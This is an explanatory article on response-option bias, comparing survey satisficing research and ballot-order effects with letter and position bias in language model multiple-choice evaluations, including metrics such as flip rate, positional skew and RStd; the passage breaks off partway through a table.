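# Response-option bias in language model evaluations and survey research on satisficing

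## What is survey satisficing, and how does a language model answer a multiple-choice question?

Response-option bias is any influence on an answer that comes from the list of options (their order, labels, wording or format) rather than the content of the question. It occurs in both survey respondents and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which researchers often test with multiple-choice questions. Survey researchers have a theory that people show this bias because they satisfice, meaning they give an answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one.

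Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, gives the example of asking whether unemployment or inflation is the most important problem facing the country today. Suppose a questionnaire lists unemployment as A and inflation as B, and the respondent answers "A". The researcher then swaps the two options and asks again, and the respondent again answers "A". The respondent has now named each problem once as the most important. Only the letter and its place at the top of the list stayed the same, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the respondent's view of the economy. A researcher who had asked only once would have recorded "unemployment" and had no reason to doubt it.

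Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that a model that answers "A" under every rotation of a four-option list has picked four different answers. Longer lists make this inconsistency worse.

### The four steps of answering a survey question

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, described the answer to an attitude question as the product of four stages: comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response selection. Most later work uses the same four. Pasek and Krosnick (2010), in *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design in Political Science*, follow an ideal respondent through them. The respondent first works out that the researcher wants to know how often he or she watches television programmes about politics. The respondent then recalls watching the news on Monday and Wednesday nights, for about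 an hour each time, nearly always with some politics in it. From this the respondent arrives at a judgement of two hours a week, and then ticks the option that contains it, "between 1 and 4 hours per week". People need not go through the stages in strict order.

Each stage takes effort. In Krosnick's account, comprehension alone requires respondents to hold the words in working memory, group them into concepts, settle on a meaning for each and then work out the meaning of the whole question. Someone answering a long questionnaire has to repeat all the stages dozens of times.

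In this model, the option list should matter mainly at the fourth stage. A respondent who has already arrived at "two hours" only has to find it. If the order of the options changes the answer, the respondent probably had no definite answer before reading them. The options can also affect respondents who are not satisficing, because careful people use them to work out what the question means. Krosnick reports that respondents sometimes read a scale numbered from 0 to 10 as running from none to a lot, and the same scale numbered from −5 to +5 as running between two opposites, and they shift their answers accordingly.

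### Krosnick's theory

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, used the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe people settling for a satisfactory solution instead of searching for the best one. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to surveys. They used data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. A random third of the 1,468 respondents rated how important it is for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty, good manners and self-control. Almost ten percent gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9 percent gave the same rating to all but one or two.

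People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), which fits the idea that those who find the task harder put less effort into it. The shortcut also changed a substantive finding. Across the full sample, the correlation between valuing self-direction in children and valuing conformity was −0.12, but it strengthened to as much as −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed the respondents who had barely differentiated. Contrary to their account, parents, who presumably care more about the topic, differentiated no more than people without children. They also conceded that their measure was crude, since it can't distinguish someone who sincerely considers all 13 qualities extremely important from someone who gives them all the same rating without thinking.

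*Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (Krosnick, 1991) later presented the full theory, which distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through every step of answering but does so carelessly, searching memory quickly, judging roughly and choosing imprecisely. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips recall and judgement, reads the question superficially and looks in its wording for a cue to an answer that would seem reasonable. If there is no cue, the respondent picks an option arbitrarily. Krosnick treats full effort and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum, with degrees of carelessness in between.

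Three conditions decide how likely satisficing is. Task difficulty covers hard wording, memories that are hard to retrieve, a fast interviewer and distractions. Ability covers skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic and having a ready-made opinion on it. Motivation depends on how much the topic matters to the respondent, whether the survey seems useful, how the interviewer behaves and how tired the respondent is. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write out Krosnick's formula:

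$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \times a_3(\text{motivation})}$$

The *a* terms are weights. Because the formula divides by a product, the conditions amplify one another instead of adding up. If all the weights are 1 and difficulty doubles from 2 to 4, the value rises from 0.2 to 0.4 for a respondent whose ability times motivation is 10. For a respondent at 5, it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which is twice the increase. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a true probability and is best read as a claim about the direction of each condition's effect and how the conditions interact.

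The evidence moderately supports that claim. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 studies published between 1987 and 2015. Among those that examined task difficulty, 74.4 percent reported a significant effect on the quality of answers, as did 68.4 percent of those that examined motivation and 60.9 percent of those that examined ability. These figures include effects in the opposite direction to the theory's predictions. The evidence that the three conditions multiply one another's effects is weaker, since only half of the 64 studies that could have tested for interactions reported any. More recently, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, surveyed members of a German online panel in six waves and found satisficing in every one. Its level did not change with repetition, regardless of respondents' ability or motivation. This counts against the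 view that satisficing is mainly fatigue that builds up from one survey to the next.

### The behaviours the theory predicts

According to Krosnick, weak satisficers choose the first option that seems acceptable. Most options in a well-designed questionnaire are reasonable, and people reading down a list tend to think of reasons to choose whichever option they are looking at, so they often settle on an early one before carefully considering the rest. When a list is read aloud, they tend to choose later options instead, because those are freshest in memory. Weak satisficers also tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which is called acquiescence, because agreeing takes less effort than evaluating.

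Strong satisficing has more varied symptoms. Respondents asked whether the government should change a policy may choose to keep things as they are, if that option is listed. When they rate several items on one scale, they may rate them all alike, as some of the 1980 respondents seem to have done. They may also answer "don't know" or, as a last resort, answer at random, which Krosnick called mental coin-flipping.

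Researchers have tested these predictions very unevenly. In the review by Roberts and colleagues, 38 of the 141 studies looked at "don't know" answers or at questions that first ask whether the respondent has an opinion, and 37 looked at identical ratings. Two looked at random answering and one at endorsing the status quo. Results were also more mixed for acquiescence and identical ratings than for option order and "don't know" answers. Every behaviour on the list has other possible causes. People may agree out of politeness, and may say "don't know" because they have no answer. Krosnick and Alwin noted in 1987 that such behaviour might reflect a wish to conform to expectations the question seems to imply, or to look good in front of the interviewer. They preferred satisficing as an explanation partly because some of the behaviours are most common among people with less skill or less motivation.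 The behaviour alone does not establish satisficing, so researchers also need to see it rise and fall with the three conditions.

### How researchers read an answer from a language model

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To ask a model a multiple-choice question, researchers write the question, list the options with a label in front of each, and usually end with a word such as "Answer:". *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows a typical example from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The question asks which condition is not allowed in a certain electronic circuit, followed by four combinations of inputs labelled A to D.

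The first-token readout takes the least computation of any way to get an answer. Without having the model generate any text, the researcher looks up the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the answer. Many measurements in this field use this method because it takes so little computation, is exactly repeatable, and gives a probability for every option. However, it ignores the probability of other openings, such as the first word of a full sentence.

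Researchers can instead let the model write its reply and read the answer from the text, which often differs from the first-token answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared how sensitive the two kinds of answer are to reordered options, and concluded that instruction-tuned models, those trained further to follow instructions, are more robust than the first-token results had suggested. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites the mismatch between written and first-token answers in a study of decision models, whose only output is a list of probabilities over the options. These models give no written answer, so the analyst has to decide how to turn each list into one reply.

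An evaluator can also leave out the labels and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option, adjusted for length. Zheng and colleagues tried this on models from 2023 and found that accuracy usually fell.

Many current models reason in writing, sometimes for pages, before they answer, but this has not reliably removed their bias towards particular options. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to think step by step, and measured how much its accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. On MMLU the spread fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 percentage points, and on a second benchmark it did not fall. That model had no special training in reasoning, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) still found extreme leanings towards "yes" or "no" among current models, including those trained to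 reason.

### Letter bias and position bias

When a model answers "A" whatever A contains, the letter may be responsible, or the place. Letter bias is a preference for a label such as "A", whatever option carries it; many papers call it token bias. Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. In an ordinary list the two always coincide, because A always comes first. Changing the order of the labels pulls them apart, as the unemployment question shows:

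| List as shown, top to bottom | Answer if the respondent believes "unemployment" | Answer if drawn to the letter A | Answer if drawn to the first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. unemployment, B. inflation | A | A | A |
| A. inflation, B. unemployment | B | A | A |
| B. unemployment, A. inflation | B | A | B |

Answers to the first list don't distinguish the three respondents. Swapping the options identifies the one with an opinion, but distinguishing the other two requires the odd-looking third list.

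A language model's letter bias can decide its answer even when the content of the options also affects it. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of each letter as the model's belief about the option's content multiplied by a letter prior, which is the estimated probability the model gives that letter before taking the content into account. The products are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the content alone would give A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.25, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, and the letter prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others. D would be the answer based on content alone, but multiplying and rescaling gives A 0.40 and D 0.32, so the first-token readout returns A.

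Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments on 2023 models to find out which bias was responsible. In the first, they shuffled the labels, as in the third list above. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the spread of accuracy across the letters fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 points. In the second, they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, and the spread dropped to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause, and that position bias was also present but irregular from model to model.

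*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling experiment and found that the results varied too much between models to rule out an effect of position. Replacing the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order did not settle the question either, because models still favoured particular symbols and the size of the bias changed unpredictably. Many tests are not designed to separate the effect of the letter from the effect of position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided option D, but it acknowledges that this method cannot show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. Most estimates of a letter prior have the same limitation, because in an ordinary list they include both effects.

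### What could carry over to a model

The theory of satisficing in humans relies heavily on boredom and fatigue, which a language model doesn't have. If each question comes in a fresh prompt, the model is in the same state for the thousandth question as for the first, so motivation has no obvious counterpart. Difficulty and ability do have counterparts, since some questions are harder for a given model than others and some models answer more of them correctly.

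*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), which gave moral questionnaires to language models, suggests that satisficing might have an analogue in models under computational constraints, but leaves testing this to future work. The idea is hard to apply to the first-token readout, because a standard model does about the same amount of computation to produce one token whether the question is easy or hard, so it has no effort to save. The idea seems more plausible for models that reason in writing, since they can stop early.

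The description of strong satisficing may fit language models better than the explanation does. A model could answer from cues in the question, without recall or judgement, and have no motive for doing so. Without motivation, Krosnick's formula reduces to difficulty divided by ability, which predicts the most bias where questions are hard and models are weak. A fixed preference for one letter would produce the same pattern, because it can change the answer only when the content supports the options almost equally. The question is therefore whether a model that answers from the option list could have worked out the answer but did not, or had no better basis for choosing.

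## How can option bias be measured separately from knowledge?

A model may do well on a multiple-choice test because it knows the answers, or because the letter it favours is often the correct one. The simplest check is to count how often it chooses each letter. *PageRecall* (2026) did this for a system that answers questions from research papers. Over 50 questions, the system chose "D" 22 times and "A" and "B" eight times each. Its accuracy of 84 percent did not reveal this imbalance.

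### Why one fixed order is not enough

Counting how often a model picks each letter is a poor measure of option bias unless the evaluator also knows where the correct answers are. If half of a test's correct answers are at D, a perfect model will answer "D" half the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore decided against counting. Uneven answer keys are a practical problem, particularly when language models write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested put the correct answer at D too rarely.

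An uneven answer key can also make a preference for one letter look like ability. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models only the answer options from 8,128 Ukrainian legal exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2 percent, above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. It answered "A" 92 percent of the time, and A was the correct answer to 29 percent of the questions. To calculate the score expected from the model's letter preferences alone, the study multiplied the rate at which the model picked each letter by the share of correct answers at that letter, then added the four products. The result was 28.7 percent, which leaves almost none of the score to be explained by the content of the options.

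Comparing accuracy between two option orders is not enough to measure option bias, because gains and losses cancel out. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, put 1,700 exam questions to Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe, and then reversed the options. One version of Jev lost 113 correct answers and gained 120. On another 176 questions, it switched from one wrong option to another. Its score rose by only seven questions, although 409 of its answers changed.

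### What each change to the prompt can separate

Evaluators separate these influences by changing one feature of the prompt while keeping the others fixed. No single change separates everything.

| Change to the prompt | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical prompt | How often the answer changes by chance | Any effect of order or labels |
| Rotate the options under fixed labels | Whether the answer follows the content | Whether the letter or the place pulls on the answer |
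| Permute the labels over fixed options | Whether the answer follows the letter | Whether the odd-looking list causes changes of its own |
| Move each option together with its label | Whether the answer depends on the place | Any preference for a letter |
| Remove the labels | Whether order matters without letters | Whether the new way of answering also changes the result |

Rotating the options could not show whether the system in the *PageRecall* test favoured the letter D or the last position, because the last option was always labelled D. *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) illustrates how swapping only the labels separates the two preferences.

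Whether a model appears stable can depend on how a study reorders the options. Song and colleagues moved each option together with its label, so a model that always answered "A" would choose the same content every time and score as perfectly stable. If the options were rotated under fixed labels, the content that model chose would change on every question. Figures from the two designs are therefore not comparable, even when both papers call them order sensitivity.

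Changing the labels to other symbols gives partial evidence of whether a model responds to an option's position or its label. In the legal exam test with hidden questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, chose the first option 9.2 percent of the time under Latin letters, 9.8 percent under Cyrillic letters and 9.0 percent under digits. Its avoidance of the first option did not depend on the particular symbol, but its rate for the last option varied more, from 31.0 percent under digits to 47.7 percent under Cyrillic letters. The study concluded that position mattered more than the label for these questions. However, all three sets of labels ran in their usual order, so avoiding whichever label comes first in a series would produce the same pattern.

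Removing the option letters does not remove all order effects. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images and text, and scored them on the text of each option instead of its letter. Their answers still depended on the order of the options.

### Flip rate and positional skew

Cyclic rotation means asking a question once per shift of its options, so that each option appears in each position once. A question with four options takes four prompts. Ok and colleagues report an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered "A" in all four rotations, so it chose each option once. It was right only in the original order, where A was heat. In the other three, it gave heat between 32 and 44 percent of the probability,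 but gave more to the option at A.

This question counts as a flip because the model chooses different content when the options are reordered, even though it always picks the same letter. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip. Positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the option positions. It is the standard deviation of the shares of those answers that fall on A, B, C and D. With four options, it ranges from 0, when the shares are equal, to 0.433, when every answer falls on one letter.

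Ok and colleagues proved that these two quantities multiply to give a common measure of option bias, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The proof depends on the fact that a question that does not flip adds the same amount to every letter's count, so it cannot make the shares uneven, whether its answer is right or wrong. For example, if a model chooses "heat" in every rotation, it gives each letter exactly once, because heat appears once at each of A, B, C and D.

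Let $K$ be the number of options and $F$ the flip rate. Let $f(r)$ be the share of all answers that land on letter $r$, and $g(r)$ the same share among the flipping questions only. The stable questions make up $1-F$ of the test and contribute $1/K$ to every letter, so

$$f(r) = (1-F)\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r)$$

Subtracting the even share $1/K$ from both sides gives

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

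Each letter's distance from an even share is thus $F$ times its distance among the flipping questions. Multiplying every distance by the same number multiplies the standard deviation by that number:

$$\text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g)$$

The left side is the unevenness of all the answers, and the right side is the flip rate times the positional skew.

For example, ten four-option questions, each asked in all four rotations, give 40 answers. On six questions, the model chooses the same option content in every rotation, which puts six answers on each letter. On the other four, it always answers "A", which adds 16 "A" answers. The shares are therefore 0.55 for "A" and 0.15 for each other letter, with a standard deviation of 0.173. Four of the ten questions flip, so the flip rate is 0.4. Those four questions alone have shares of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.433. Multiplying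 0.433 by the flip rate also gives 0.173.

This calculation needs no answer key, so it also works for opinion questions. It does require balanced orderings, in which every option appears in every position equally often. Otherwise, a question the model answers consistently can tilt the shares, for example if the model's chosen option happens to be at A in three of four orders. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders instead of the rotations, the overall deviation typically differed from the product by about a sixth. The identity is only arithmetic and does not explain why a model flips or favours a letter. To investigate this, Ok and colleagues compared models and found that the flip rate varies with accuracy and uncertainty, while the skew varies with the letter prior.

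### Accuracy at each letter: RStd and the placement range

Zheng and colleagues proposed a different measure, RStd, which compares a model's accuracy across letters instead of counting how often it chooses each one. The evaluator groups the questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculates the share the model gets right in each group, and takes the standard deviation of these shares. RStd is the "spread of accuracy" in their experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo. An answer key that uses some letters more than others distorts RStd less than it distorts a simple count of the model's choices.

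When the options have a single fixed order, however, RStd compares different questions for each letter, and those with the answer D may be harder. Hanna and Feng (2026) demonstrated this in *A, B, C, or Stable?* with a method that can't have a position bias. They showed four models one option at a time, without letters or a list, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. RStd on MMLU was still between 2.3 and 3.6 percentage points. Part of the reason was options such as "all of the above", which make little sense when shown alone. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 questions, and in 37 of them it was option D. Without those 41 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on questions with the answer D rose from 77.4 to 82.6 percent.

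Rotating the options removes this problem, because each question's correct answer appears once at each letter and the evaluator compares the same questions throughout. However, rotation causes trouble with options like "all of the above", which refers to nothing when it is listed first.

Ok and colleagues showed that RStd can be decomposed in a similar way under balanced orderings. The model answers a stable question correctly in every rotation or in none, so that question adds the same amount to the accuracy at each letter. Only flipping questions can make those accuracies differ. Balanced RStd therefore equals the flip rate times the standard deviation, across letters, of accuracy on the flipping questions.

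The placement range is easier to interpret. It is the model's highest accuracy minus its lowest when the evaluator places all the correct answers at each letter in turn. In the ten-question example, suppose the model gets five of its six stable questions right. It always answers "A" on the other four, so it gets them right only when the correct answer is at A. Its accuracy is then 0.9 with the correct answers at A and 0.5 with them at any other letter, which gives a placement range of 0.4 and an RStd of 0.173. In a single fixed order, the same model could score from 50 to 90 percent, depending on how many of those four questions have their correct answer at A.

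Zheng and colleagues found such ranges in models from 2023. LLaMA-30B, for example, scored 53.1 percent on MMLU in the original order, 68.2 percent when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2 percent when every correct answer was moved to D. Ok and colleagues later found an average placement range of 16.7 points in a large group of open models, on tests with at least three options.

Moving the correct answer also directly tests whether a model uses the content. If its choices ignored the content, its accuracy with the correct answer at a given letter would equal the rate at which it picks that letter. Those rates add up to 1, so the four accuracies would too. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* applied this test to 400 of its legal questions, still hiding the question text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2 percent with the correct answer at A and 65.0 percent with it at D, a strong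 preference for D over A. But its four accuracies added up to 1.427, so it was also using the content of the options. Averaging over the four placements removes the preference and leaves an accuracy of about 36 percent, compared with 25 percent for a model that ignores the content.

### How one score can hide different behaviour

Since a bias score such as the deviation of the letter shares is a product, very different models can have the same score. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 four-option questions in all four rotations:

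| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with one stable answer | 20 | 80 |
| Questions that always get "A" | 20 | 20 |
| Questions whose answer changes without favouring any letter | 60 | 0 |
| Shares of A, B, C and D | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the shares | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Flip rate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Positional skew | 0.108 | 0.433 |

Both models habitually answer "A" on 20 questions. Model X also changes its choice on 60 others, but those changes are spread evenly over the letters, so they do not change the shares. An evaluator who looked only at the shares would consider the models equally biased, even though the order of the options affects four out of five of Model X's answers and one in five of Model Y's.

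The flip rate also limits how accurate each model can be. Every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer in its four rotations, because the model chooses at least two options and only one is correct. A question that always gets "A" produces three wrong answers, because the correct answer is in position A only once. Model X therefore gives at least 120 wrong answers out of 400 and cannot exceed 70 percent accuracy. Model Y gives at least 60 and cannot exceed 85 percent.

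RStd and flip rate also diverge in real models. In Hanna and Feng's tests on MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an RStd of only 0.42 points but flipped on 22.5 percent of questions. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but its flip rate barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.3 percent. Judged by RstD alone, the correction looks successful because the model became about equally accurate wherever the correct answer appeared, but it still changed its answer on more than half the questions.

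A flip rate is also incomplete without a measure of direction. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used Jev to compare pairs of political statements in two replications of earlier studies, and showed each pair in both orders. Swapping the statements changed 8.8 percent of choices in the first replication and 8.5 percent in the second. Jev favoured the second statement by 3.6 points of probability in the first replication, while the average preference in the other was 0.3 points.

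### Orders the rotations miss

Four rotations miss some flips. When Ok and colleagues ran some models through all 24 possible orders of four options, the average flip rate rose from 37.7 percent under the rotations to 47.2 percent. About one in ten questions that were stable under the rotations flipped under another, equally balanced set of four orders, so a question can only be called stable under the orders tried. Rotations therefore understate how often order matters for each model, but they are adequate for comparing models because the ranking hardly changed.

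Rotation mostly keeps neighbouring options together. With four options, the one that starts at A comes directly before the one that starts at B in three of the four rotations. Rotation may therefore miss cases where an answer depends on which option comes just before another. For this reason, *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which trains models to answer consistently, adds the reversed list to the four rotations. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since ten options have more than 3.6 million orders but only ten rotations.

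### Chance changes that look like order effects

Many models choose partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95 percent of the time, regardless of option order. The chance that it gives that answer four times in a row is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81 percent, so four rotations would show an apparent flip rate of about 19 percent. Running the same prompt twice would show disagreement on only about 10 percent of questions. A set of reordered prompts therefore has to be compared with an equal number of identical ones.

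Song and colleagues compared eight identical requests with eight that each put the options in a different order. For six general language models from 2026, reordering raised the share of questions that received more than one answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gave more than one answer to 46.3 percent of questions across identical requests and to 51.1 percent with reordering. For the first of two versions of Jev, the share rose from about 15 to 41 percent, so most of its changes came from the order.

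The small differences for the general models do not prove that they have little option bias. Each label moved with its option, so the experiment could not detect a preference for a letter. A question whose answer already changes by chance also counts as changed in both conditions, even if order affects it too, so the difference may understate the effect of order on an erratic model.

Setting a model to its least random mode reduces the problem but doesn't always eliminate it. When *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* ran the same test twice in that mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its letter on 132 of the 8,128 legal questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none. Running the same models through a different provider changed between 5 and 7 percent of the letters. Ok and colleagues kept closed models out of their main comparison because those models' answers varied substantially between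 repeated runs, compared with the effect of reordering the options.

Even a model with no randomness will flip on some questions, because two options are about equally good or because it has almost no knowledge of the answer. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of another decision model, notes that the flip rate therefore does not fall to zero on ambiguous questions. It compares models only on identical questions, since a test with more ambiguous questions would make any model look more biased.

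### Stable answers can be wrong

A low flip rate is not evidence of knowledge. When Song and colleagues asked Jev each question eight times, it gave the same wrong answer every time on more than 37 percent of the questions. Even when all eight answers agreed, they were correct only about 54 percent of the time. Hanna and Feng hid the options, had the model write a free answer, and matched that text to the most similar option. This produced a flip rate of zero because the model never saw the order of the options. With this method, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU fell from 81.8 to 46.7 percent, counting replies that matched no option as wrong.

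## Do people and models favour the first or the last option?

People tend to favour early options when they read a list and late options when they hear one, though both effects are usually small. Some language models favour the first option, some the last and some one in the middle. Part of what looks like a preference for a position is a preference for the letter that labels the option.

### Lists that people read

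Survey researchers measure order effects with split-ballot experiments, in which randomly chosen parts of a sample get the same question with its options in different orders. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a well-known set of these experiments in the United States between 1971 and 1980. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) reviewed such experiments in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, when the results were still confusing. Many experiments had found no effect of order, while the others had found either primacy, an advantage for early options, or recency, an advantage for late ones. Primacy seemed more common in long lists, so Krosnick and Alwin tested a long one.

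They used the 1984 General Social Survey, in which interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. Two-thirds of the respondents saw the usual order and one-third saw it reversed. Here are five of the 13 qualities:

| Quality | Place in usual order | Place in reversed order | Chosen in usual order | Chosen in reversed order |
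|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Acts like a boy or a girl | 7 | 7 | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Seven of the 13 qualities were significantly more popular when listed near the top of the card, by between 4.5 and 17.3 percentage points. Good manners dropped from fifth most popular to eleventh when it moved from the top to the bottom. Honesty ranked first in both orders, though the size of its lead changed. Reversing the order also changed the correlations between individual qualities but barely changed the broad dimension of values underlying them.

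Interviewers then asked the same people for the three least important qualities. Order made almost no difference, and only one of the 13 qualities, good manners, changed significantly. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that respondents were by then familiar with the list and had three fewer items to consider. If so, the advantage of being listed early depends on how demanding the list is when people first see it.

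The experiment did not assign people to the two orders purely at random, and those who saw the usual order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

### Questions that people hear

The largest body of evidence on spoken options comes from Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*. They analysed 548 split-ballot experiments from Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. Every question had two options, and about half the respondents heard them in each order. For each experiment, the researchers subtracted the percentage of people who chose an option when it came first from the percentage who chose it when it came last, so a positive result means recency, a tendency to favour the last option.

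The average recency effect was 2.19 percentage points. On a question that divides the public evenly, an effect of that size would give about 51 percent to the option the interviewer read last. Recency was statistically significant in 19.2 percent of the experiments. Primacy was significant in 1.8 percent, which is no more than chance would produce. The remaining 79 percent showed no significant effect, even though the average experiment had 853 respondents. McClendon (1991), in *Acquiescence and Recency Response-Order Effects in Interview Surveys*, had also found extensive recency effects in telephone interviews, on questions about lawyers, self-esteem and social alienation.

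The recency effect depends on how the interviewer phrases the question. A question that begins "Which of the following" prompts people to wait until they have heard every option. "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after its first sentence, so a listener may form an answer at once and accept the first option that matches it. Recency almost disappeared in the second kind of question, where it was 1.54 points weaker than in the first. It was 1.92 points stronger when the options were full sentences than when they were single words.

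Holbrook and colleagues looked for the cause in recordings of 71 interviews. Interviewers paused an average of 0.38 seconds after a first sentence that sounded complete, and 0.32 seconds between the two options of a question without such a break. The difference fits the explanation, but it was marginally significant and came from one question of each type.

They also warn that listeners may be answering a question carelessly even when it shows no order effect, because those who choose the first option can cancel out those who choose the last.

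### Why reading and hearing might differ

Satisficing readers may stop at the first acceptable option, and Krosnick and Alwin give two further reasons to expect primacy on a printed card. Readers use the early options as the standard for judging the rest, and they give the later options less thought because their minds are already occupied with the earlier ones.

Respondents who hear the options from an interviewer have little time to think about the early ones. The second option interrupts any thinking about the first, and the longest pause usually comes after the last option, so respondents think about that one most and also have it freshest in memory. The prediction is less clear for long spoken lists. People tend to remember the beginning of a list as well as its end, so they could favour options at both ends over those in the middle.

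The two main experiments fit this account but do not test it directly against alternatives. Krosnick and Alwin's respondents read 13 options and picked three, while Gallup's heard two and picked one. The experiments differed in list length, type of choice and how people received the options, and any of these could have reversed the effect. A clean test would put the same question to random groups in print and by voice. Schwarz and colleagues (1990), in *The Impact of Administration Mode*, concluded that the way researchers administer a survey affects whether order effects appear. But Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, still described the conditions for primacy and recency as poorly specified and many of the findings as apparently inconsistent.

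### Candidates on a ballot

Elections show how printed order affects choices that have real consequences. Before each election, California randomly reorders the alphabet and lists candidates in that order. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used this lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002.

Ho and Imai detected no effect on major-party candidates in general elections, where the party label next to each name already gives voters a lot of information. In party primaries, where the label doesn't distinguish the candidates, being listed first gained major-party candidates one to three percentage points. In nonpartisan races, it gained candidates two to three points. Ho and Imai estimate that the name order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 percent of the primaries they examined.

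Earlier studies reported much larger effects in general elections. One found that George W. Bush gained 9.5 points in California in 2000 by being listed first on the ballot instead of last. Ho and Imai attribute such estimates partly to researchers testing many candidates and mistaking chance differences for real effects. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, also found little systematic evidence of an order effect in California's 1998 general election.

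Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, took the same approach to 29,076 nonpartisan local elections held between 1995 and 2021. Candidates listed first received 33 percent of the vote on average and the others 22.9 percent, but most of that gap arises because first-listed candidates come disproportionately from races with few candidates, where average shares are higher. For example, half the candidates in a two-person race are listed first and the average share is 50 percent, while in a ten-person race one in ten is listed first and the average share is 10 percent. After allowing for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues estimated that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share, which raised the chance of winning by about five percentage points.

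Freeder and colleagues attribute the advantage to satisficing, in which voters who know little about the candidates choose the first acceptable name. They expected a larger advantage when local elections coincide with a presidential election, which brings out more people who haven't followed local politics. The estimated advantage was 1.5 points in those elections and 1.1 points in elections at other times, but the difference was not statistically significant. Election results also can't show how individual voters read the ballot.

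### Which options models favour

Early studies of language models showed that the order of the options affected results before they showed which options benefited. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that reordering the options could cut accuracy by 13 to 75 percent, as cited in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the time usually explained this by saying that models favoured certain positions in the list.

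That same year, Zheng and colleagues tested models on MMLU with all the correct answers placed at one letter at a time. A model's accuracy with the correct answers at D minus its accuracy with them at A shows how much more often the model chooses an option when that option is last rather than first. This figure can be compared with those from the telephone experiments on people.

| Model | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D | Last minus first |
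|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | −27.0 |
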